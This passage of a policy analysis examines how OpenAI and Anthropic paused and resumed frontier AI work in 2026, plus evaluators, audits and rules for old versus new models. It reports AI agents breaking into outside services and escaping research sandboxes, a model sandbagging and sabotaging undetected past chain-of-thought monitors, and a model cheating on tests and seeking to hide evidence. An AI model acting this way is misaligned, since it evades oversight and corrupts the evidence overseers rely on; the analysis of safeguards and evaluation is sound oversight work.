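If OpenAI had rerun 20 failures and caught every one, it could have been 95% confident only that the safeguards miss fewer than about 14% of such actions. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 reruns without a miss. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so if nothing happens in a rerun, the model may not have tried the action. Only the reruns in which it did try should count.

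The judgement about severity also needs independent review. In one of the missed actions, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources. OpenAI may be right that this did little harm, but an independent reviewer might have given more weight to what the model was trying to do.

OpenAI's general defence is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so testing has to include limited use, with close monitoring and the power to stop. That is a good reason to start with a few staff, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't publish the results of the test it used to end the suspension.

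One day after this disclosure, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The company had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for that evaluation, so its evidence that the safeguards worked didn't apply. A decision to restart a model therefore needs to specify which activities it covers, because evidence about staff using a model with a monitor running can't justify running a security test without one.

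### OpenAI's training pauses in August and September

The Hugging Face attack led to a much broader interruption. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some resume under tighter controls.

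The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence that the models would behave. It moved safety research into the newly secured environments first. This is sensible, because researchers can't test protections for a model they can't run. But "pause" therefore covered anything from a complete stop to a move to a different computing environment, and outsiders couldn't tell how much work had continued.

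The largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company first put new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI does not appear to have published the evidence from the smaller runs that persuaded it to go ahead.

Three weeks later, on 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

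OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to escape from the research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and errors in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before restarting. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that the company has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

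This is the best evidence OpenAI has given for any of its restarts, because the test was designed to make the safeguards fail and the company reported that they did. However, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There could still be difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. Easy routes that the monitors would notice are tolerable only if someone can stop the model in time, so the 35 seconds is important.

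This account became public on 23 October, three weeks after the restart. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

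The September pause stopped training and internal use, but customers apparently kept their access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. This reverses the usual rule, which is stricter for public release than for training and internal use. The decision can be defended in this case because the weakness was in the research environment and the released product had other safeguards. A company that found a fault in the model itself would not have this reason to keep the public version available.

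### Holding back the next model

OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's greater ability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI does not appear to have released the model by early December, or to have said what result would allow its release.

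GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout. OpenAI may have held the new model, GPT-6.1, to a strict design level and the old one to a looser remediation level, or it may have applied one standard to both and found that GPT-6.1 behaved worse. Nobody outside the company can tell which without scores for both models on the same tests.

Anthropic went further on 30 November and postponed a model it had not yet begun to train. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Pre-training will start in January instead of November. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay, and reports that Anthropic had used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.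 Anthropic is also moving engineers from improving the models' abilities to working on safety, and it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Its existing models remain available, so the pause in effect separates models by age, with the announcement as the cut-off date. This is easy to carry out and harms no existing customers, but it doesn't reduce the danger from models already in use.

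Under a separate rule on internal use, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build later ones, so that the model can't immediately speed up work on its successor. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to commercial pressure. A waiting period is easy to understand, and staff can't argue about whether they have met it. But the 14 days help only if somebody uses them to test the model and can extend the wait when the results are bad.

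The threshold for starting the postponed training is even less definite. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company has done a great deal of work to make 18,000 repairs, but that count doesn't show how many serious vulnerabilities remain.

### GPT-6 Astra, the hardest case

OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that the model had reached the level at which the company's own rules call for a halt. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance.

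OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and requires those safeguards before release. With Astra, OpenAI paused the activities that did not meet its stricter security controls and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development, as the framework required.

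Whether OpenAI complied depends on how one reads two phrases. The halt applies only once a model reaches Critical, and in August OpenAI had only failed to rule this out, so it acted more cautiously than a literal reading required. But the halt also ends once the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, which could take much less time than proving that they work. The largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra, restarted four days before OpenAI announced that the current version had reached Critical. The strongest commitment in the framework therefore never produced the complete stop that many readers would have expected.

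To justify the release, OpenAI had to cover two dangers. Criminals might use Astra for attacks, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had requested. OpenAI reported large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, on both:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused forbidden requests for hacking help that were designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
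| Tried to attack nearby security systems instead of doing its task, with the usual safeguards off | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

These results show that Astra behaves better than Sol, but OpenAI had rated Sol only High. A model that can do far more damage with each successful attack may cause more harm overall even if it fails less often. OpenAI needed to show that the remaining risk was acceptable for a Critical model, and a comparison with a less dangerous model can't show that on its own.

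Astra's own refusals stopped 91.5% of the test requests and failed on the other 8.5%. By the rough estimates in section 4, a company with a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have to limit exposure to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access allows. If that 1.5% were comparable with Astra's 8.5% failure rate, the filters and monitors would have to stop more than four-fifths of the requests Astra failed to refuse. They may well do so, since the test requests were unusually hard to refuse and OpenAI had other layers of protection. But OpenAI's published case doesn't include a figure for all the layers together.

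OpenAI restricted the most dangerous functions instead of withholding the whole model. A small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work first, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refuses more requests. OpenAI warned that this version might also interrupt legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the interruptions could affect tasks unrelated to security.

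The restrictions on Astra are a reasonable use of release conditions. In the estimates in section 4, limiting a model to vetted users removes almost all of the added harm, while safety filters on a public model remove less than half. Astra's restrictions are meant to give the public a useful model while keeping the risk from its hacking abilities close to that of a model limited to vetted users. If people learn to get around them, the release becomes much more like that of a public model with safety filters.

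OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, disclosed a serious weakness in the argument. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being noticed, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage undetected. OpenAI said these results came mostly from tests in which the model was told to hide, and that Astra normally respects restrictions better than Sol.

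That answer is fair but incomplete. Monitoring is supposed to protect the public if the model behaves badly, so a monitor that works mainly on a well-behaved model protects less than it seems to. If a model can underperform unnoticed, other test results are also harder to trust. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding on the day of release, but it did not explain how much worse the result would have had to be to delay the launch.

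### What would have to be true to restart

Critics of OpenAI argue that its bar for resumption is circular because it depends on the unpublished Critical standard discussed in section 1. When OpenAI announced that Astra was ready, it said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its framework uses the same phrase for models at the lower High level, so readers can't tell what extra protection the Critical level required.

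The critics see the same gap throughout the industry. Companies and researchers have published numerical thresholds for the abilities that should force a developer to act, but hardly any for the safeguards that should allow it to continue. The main exception is security for model weights, where the research organisation RAND has published a scale of security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand. For everything else, the usual requirement is that the company reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

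OpenAI says it will slow or stop development whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and it cites its August pause as proof that it keeps this promise. In November, while also working on its new framework and safety cases, it brought in four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic holds that nobody yet knows enough to specify the right safeguards in advance.

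OpenAI's pauses were real and expensive, so its commitments meant something. But the pauses mostly show that the company will stop, and critics object to how it starts again. Outside assessors can help only if they know what standard to apply.

Anthropic's point is stronger. Each of these failures surprised the company involved, and a list of required tests written a year earlier would probably have missed it. But a company can decide in advance what kind of evidence it will require without knowing what will go wrong. For example, it could promise that after any serious failure, it will rerun the same situation at least 300 times with the new safeguards, have an outside group grade the severity of the results, and publish them before restoring the model, which it will do only if there are no serious misses. This promise would have applied equally well to the long-running model and the September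 escape.

The same form would work for deployed systems, but with the steps in a different order. While Larch 4 is offline, its customers have no service, so its owner might restore a restricted version after the first successful tests and the other functions later. Larch 5 has no customers, so its owner can wait for all the evidence. The resumption bar for full service should be the same for both models, because dangerous help from the older model puts users at no less risk.

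### Holding companies to earlier promises

Under one proposal, companies would imagine what they would have promised several years ago and act as if they had promised it, so that their standards don't shift as models improve. Someone writing in 2020 might have said that development should pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Supporters argue that AI models have now done these things, or come close, and that companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place. They say an ambiguous result should be enough to justify a pause, since the aim is to stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

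People get used to alarming results that arrive gradually, and a company under pressure to release a model can find reasons to discount the latest result. A threshold is harder to relax if it was chosen before anyone had a product to sell. OpenAI acted in August because it "could not rule out" a Critical rating, which shows that a company can apply a threshold even when it is unclear whether a model has reached it.

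Nobody can know what a company would have promised in 2020, so how strict a promise people imagine will depend on whether they want a pause. Early promises can also be mistaken, because people wrote them before they knew how the systems would work. A rule that lets work resume only when safety researchers agree could keep a company waiting indefinitely, because those researchers disagree about a great deal.

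Companies' published policies offer a firmer version of the same test. Two examples from 2023 are OpenAI's limit of "medium" risk for released models and Anthropic's promise to pause. A company that no longer follows such a commitment could be asked what its old rule would have required for each new model and why it now thinks the rule was wrong.

Applying a company's old promises would not always produce a stricter result. Astra refuses so many hacking requests that it might have scored medium and passed under OpenAI's flawed 2023 method for rating safeguards. The company would therefore have to keep the limit but replace the faulty test.

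## Checking and enforcing two levels

By December 2026, outside evaluators could examine some of the leading AI companies from the inside, but few could make the companies act on their findings. METR's staff at Anthropic can read internal documents and publish their conclusions, but can't make the company fix a model. The European Commission can order a model off the market (see section 5), but its staff don't work inside the companies. A two-level scheme needs both inside access and the power to enforce, at different steps.

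### From the list of models to the decision to restore

Suppose a regulator applies the age-based rule from section 1 to the company behind the Larch models. A model already in use may complete up to 35 of the 50 hacking tasks, and a new one up to 25.

The company starts by listing every model it runs or trains, including old versions that a few business customers still use and models that only its staff can use. Each entry gives the version of the weights, the tools and filters around them, and who has access. An inspector then looks for missing entries by comparing the list with computing records and customers' bills. A large model is hard to keep out of both sets of records because it uses many chips and usually has paying customers.

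Next, somebody decides which level applies to each model. The company can propose a level, but if it also has the final say, it will tend to put doubtful cases at the lenient one. To make the decision, an outside official would need the release dates, the training records and a log of every change.

Testers then give both models the same tasks, tools and computing budget. A government institute or an independent evaluator could run these tests but would need a version of each model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. For Larch 4, the testers also need the company's records of banned accounts and of requests that got past its filters.

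Suppose Larch 5 completes 30 tasks, and Larch 4, with newer tools, now completes 38. Both are over their limits, but only Larch 4 needs a deadline, because the public already uses it every day. The company can hold back Larch 5 until it has added safeguards. For Larch 4, the regulator could set a shorter deadline for a higher risk, as aviation authorities do, and order the company to block hacking requests from unverified accounts in the meantime. To set a sensible deadline, the regulator has to know how many people use Larch 4 and which hospitals or other essential services depend on it.

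If the company misses the deadline, someone with legal authority has to restrict the model or impose a penalty. Inspectors can check a restriction on Larch 4 without the company's help by opening ordinary accounts and sending requests that the filters should block. They can't do this with Larch 5, so they would need its access logs or a colleague inside the company.

Many governments are poorly prepared for this step. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

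Finally, the evaluators who found the problem repeat the failed tests with the safeguards in place. An official with no stake in the company's revenue then decides whether the evidence meets the resumption bar. The repaired model gets a new entry on the list because the old test results no longer apply to it.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model may do serious damage inside the company before release, much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

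On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms under which six METR employees work at Anthropic. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions and can only require redactions in narrow categories that it fixed beforehand. METR can publicly object if it finds the redactions excessive. The team has no access to customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general,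 the architecture of the models.

The ban on customer data is reasonable for privacy, but it makes a remediation level harder to check than a design level. The best evidence about a deployed model is how people use it, so METR would have to rely on Anthropic's counts of misuse, or on summaries that leave out customers' identities and messages. METR can look at the records directly for a model in training.

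Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders.

OpenAI's arrangements with the four organisations named in section 7, agreed in November, are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.

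In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't see the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

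These limits would matter a great deal under a two-level rule. An evaluator allowed to study only one training run can help decide whether Larch 5 meets its design level, but can't find out whether the company left Larch 4 off the list.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if the company is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious.

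How evaluators should be paid is also unsettled. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. By that standard, Accenture shouldn't decide whether an Anthropic model has reached its remediation level.

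### Legal duties and promises

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

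The accord covers both old and new models and calls for companies to fix the problems they identify. But it does not define how serious a problem must be to require a fix, or how soon the company must make it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignored it would break a promise to the president without breaking the law.

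Two laws that California's governor signed on 9 September deal with auditors. One, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and must set out how to suspend one that misrepresents its findings. An auditor may accept a normal fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

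The companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier draft also let people report auditors' misconduct to the state, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the enacted version may differ.

*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country. The framework applies more to auditors than to AI companies, because developers don't have to hire an auditor. Companies do have some reason to pay for a recognised audit, since a court can consider it in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The agency's criteria could also be useful in Illinois, where audits become compulsory in 2028.

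The federal testing agreements and pre-release review described in section 6 are voluntary too. EY dates the agreements to 5 May 2026. The review applies to "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On 9 September a coalition was still asking the president to publish the details (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a heavily updated Larch 4 would count as a new model.

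| Means of checking | Models already in use | New models | Who can compel a correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company self-assessment | As the company's policy provides | As the company's policy provides | California's attorney general, if a large developer breaks its published framework |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal access without customer data | Internal access | Nobody; METR can publish |
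| Evaluators at OpenAI | Selected models | Selected models and one large training run | Nobody; evaluators can publish within limits |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | If the company hires an auditor | If the company hires an auditor | Nobody |
| White House accord | Controls and an outside evaluator | Controls and an outside evaluator | Nobody |
| US federal testing | Not part of the pre-release review | Voluntary access before release | Nobody, under the review itself |
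| EU AI Act | Full duties from August 2027 | Duties already apply | European Commission |

A company could make its two levels binding by publishing them in the framework that California requires it to follow (see section 6). It could also write them into contracts with large customers, who could then demand a refund if the company kept selling a model above its remediation level.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing scoring rule

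Good access and legal powers don't help if people can't agree on the result. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without its usual restrictions, and access to the model's raw reasoning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model, Sol, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

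METR's estimate of one model's time horizon depended on how it treated cheating in the same set of runs. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

Now suppose a regulator had set a design level of 24 hours for new models and a remediation level of 100 hours for models already in use:

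| How the evaluator treats cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | New model, limit 24 hours | Model in use, limit 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Within limit | Within limit |
| Discards the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over limit | Within limit |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Over limit | Over limit |

Because the estimate is uncertain, the verdict could also depend on who has the burden of proof. If the company has to show that its model is below the limit, the upper end of the interval should be used. Sol would then fail the design level even with cheating counted as failure, because 40 hours is more than 24. If the regulator has to show that the model is above the limit, the lower end should be used, and Sol would pass both levels in the first two rows. A scheme could sensibly put the burden on the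 company before release and on the regulator afterwards, when a mistake would cut off existing customers, but it would have to specify this in advance.

None of the three ways of counting is clearly right. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, though it might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. If the regulator is worried about hacking, a successful attack on the test is evidence of that ability.

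METR's usual rule also creates a bad incentive if a legal limit depends on it. The more a model cheats, the lower its measured time horizon, so a company could benefit from not correcting the cheating. It would be better to report cheating separately and treat the test as invalid if the cheating exceeded a set rate. The testers would then have to repair the tasks and run them again before a new model could be released. This would sometimes delay a harmless model because a tester had built a task badly, so the testers should have a deadline too.

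Before anyone sees a score, the rule needs to specify what counts as cheating, who decides, and how many usable tasks must remain. It must also specify the instructions, tools and computing budget, since METR thinks prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The rule must also say how to treat results beyond the range the test can measure. METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement, and a regulator can't fairly enforce a limit of 100 hours with a test that is unreliable at that length.

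METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores OpenAI had shared. That was a reasonable expert judgement, but it would be hard to defend in court against a company or a victim who argued for a different number. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

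A similar problem arises in tests of how safely models respond to harmful requests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) rewrote test questions in several ways and scored 18 models' answers, giving safer answers higher scores. When they counted only each model's worst answer to a question instead of the average, the scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A model that averaged 70 could therefore score anywhere from 33 to 56 when only its worst answers count.

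Scoring a question by its worst answer is more relevant to misuse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works. But it is also more sensitive to faulty questions, because one bad rewrite can determine the score. In a blind check, 83% of the sampled rewrites still tested the same harm as the original.

### Ways around the stricter level

**Calling a new model an update** is the easiest way for a company to keep the earlier model's date and avoid the stricter level, as it probably can with Larch 4.1 in the EU. To prevent this, an outsider could decide which models count as new, and treat a changed model as new until the company shows that its dangerous abilities have not grown. But urgent repairs also change a model. Companies will postpone security fixes if every fix brings the stricter level, and if fixes are exempt, they can release a more capable model in the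 same update as a fix. The outsider would then have to test the two parts separately, which is difficult when one training run produced both.

**Keeping an old model in service** can be attractive because it avoids the stricter level, just as strict rules for new power stations encouraged owners to keep old ones. There is no public evidence that an AI company has done this for that reason. But the owner of Larch 4 could leave its weights unchanged, give it better tools every few months, and sell it as a cheaper alternative to Larch 5. Setting a final date for the lenient level would limit this, but if the company can't release Larch 5 by then, customers will press the regulator for an extension.

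It might be better to apply the lenient level to existing customers rather than to the model. Customers who already depend on Larch 4 could keep it for a fixed period, while new customers would get access only if the model met the design level. This protects the people whose losses justified the leniency. It is harder to enforce when an existing customer resells access through its own product, because the number of people using that account can keep growing.

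**Many small changes** can add up to a new model even if no single change counts as one. Suppose an update counts as new only if it adds more than three tasks to the score. A company could take a model from 20 tasks to 35 in five updates of three tasks each. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one would fix this. The second update would then count as new, because it would bring the total gain to six tasks.

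Chance makes small changes hard to detect. A model that completes 60% of tasks on average will often complete three or four more or fewer than the expected 30 in a set of fifty. To distinguish an improvement of three tasks in fifty from luck with reasonable confidence, testers would need more than 500 tasks for each version. Comparing a new version with the last one fully assessed helps because the total change is larger, but the company must still repeat the full assessment by a set date, whatever the scores show.

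METR's work shows both the use and the limits of such comparisons. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain severe risks. It then judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement, but still measured the model's time horizon, which was about 2 hours 42 minutes. The lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is about four times as long, though the two measurements may not be strictly comparable. A finding about the next incremental improvement therefore can't safely be applied to all later ones.

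**Models that behave differently when tested** could defeat the scheme even if the company were honest. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The proposed remedy is to also examine records from training and everyday internal use, where a model has less reason to think that someone is testing it.

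But good behaviour in those records is also ambiguous. Sol's obvious faults somewhat reassured METR because they showed that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide them. Larch 5 could therefore look safer than Larch 4 either because it misbehaves less or because it hides its misbehaviour better. Evaluators could plant known examples of misbehaviour in the records to see whether the company's monitors catch them. This would measure how well the monitors detect the kinds of misbehaviour people thought of, but a capable model might find others.

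### Independent tiers and evidence that expires

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who may use each AI system. These bodies would sort systems into three tiers: one for learning, one for research and development, and one for the most capable models, which only vetted organisations could use. They would assess each system's capability, ability to act alone, field of use, purpose and safety record, and assign it the highest tier that any of these factors indicates.

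A regulator could place a system in the next tier up until its developer shows that it is safe. This would have temporarily settled the dispute over Sol by counting the uncertainty against release. But one unreliable test could put a harmless system in a restrictive tier. The tiers also don't depend on a system's age, so a regulator would have to add a remediation level for systems already in use. Nobody appears to have tried the proposal, and America's testing institute could not run it with its current voluntary access.

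*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) covers what happens after the first decision. Each piece of evidence would record the exact system it came from, an expiry date and the parts of the system it depends on. The system includes the model's weights, tools, permissions and safeguards. When one part changes, only the evidence that depends on it would become invalid.

If Larch 4 were given better tools, its old score of eighteen hacking tasks would immediately stop being valid, even though its weights had not changed. Evidence about how well the company protects those weights from theft could remain valid. This method is the most direct answer to accumulated changes, but it requires knowing which evidence depends on which part of the system. That is fairly clear for a filter or a permission, but much less clear for the weights, because a little further training can affect behaviour that seems unrelated.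 Srivastava demonstrates the method on an invented customer-service agent that handles refunds, and states that none of it has been empirically validated.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) come closest to a real trial in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They applied their own assessment procedure to a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm, and to one that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They interviewed the people responsible for each system, compared its development and results with a list of good practices, and wrote recommendations. They also asked six experts to judge the procedure.

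Kim and colleagues found early evidence that the procedure was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. They also found that its timing mattered, and they call for larger and longer studies. The result is encouraging for public agencies and ordinary companies. It is less informative about the most advanced models, because neither system was one, and the assessors gave constructive advice and had no limit to enforce.

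Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design that could be used for a first trial at a leading laboratory. Evaluators would try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the outcome. Anthropic could publish a remediation level for one model in service and a design level for one in training, along with the scoring rules, and claim that each model meets its level. METR's team could test both claims with the access it already has, provided Anthropic also gave it misuse counts without the underlying customer data.
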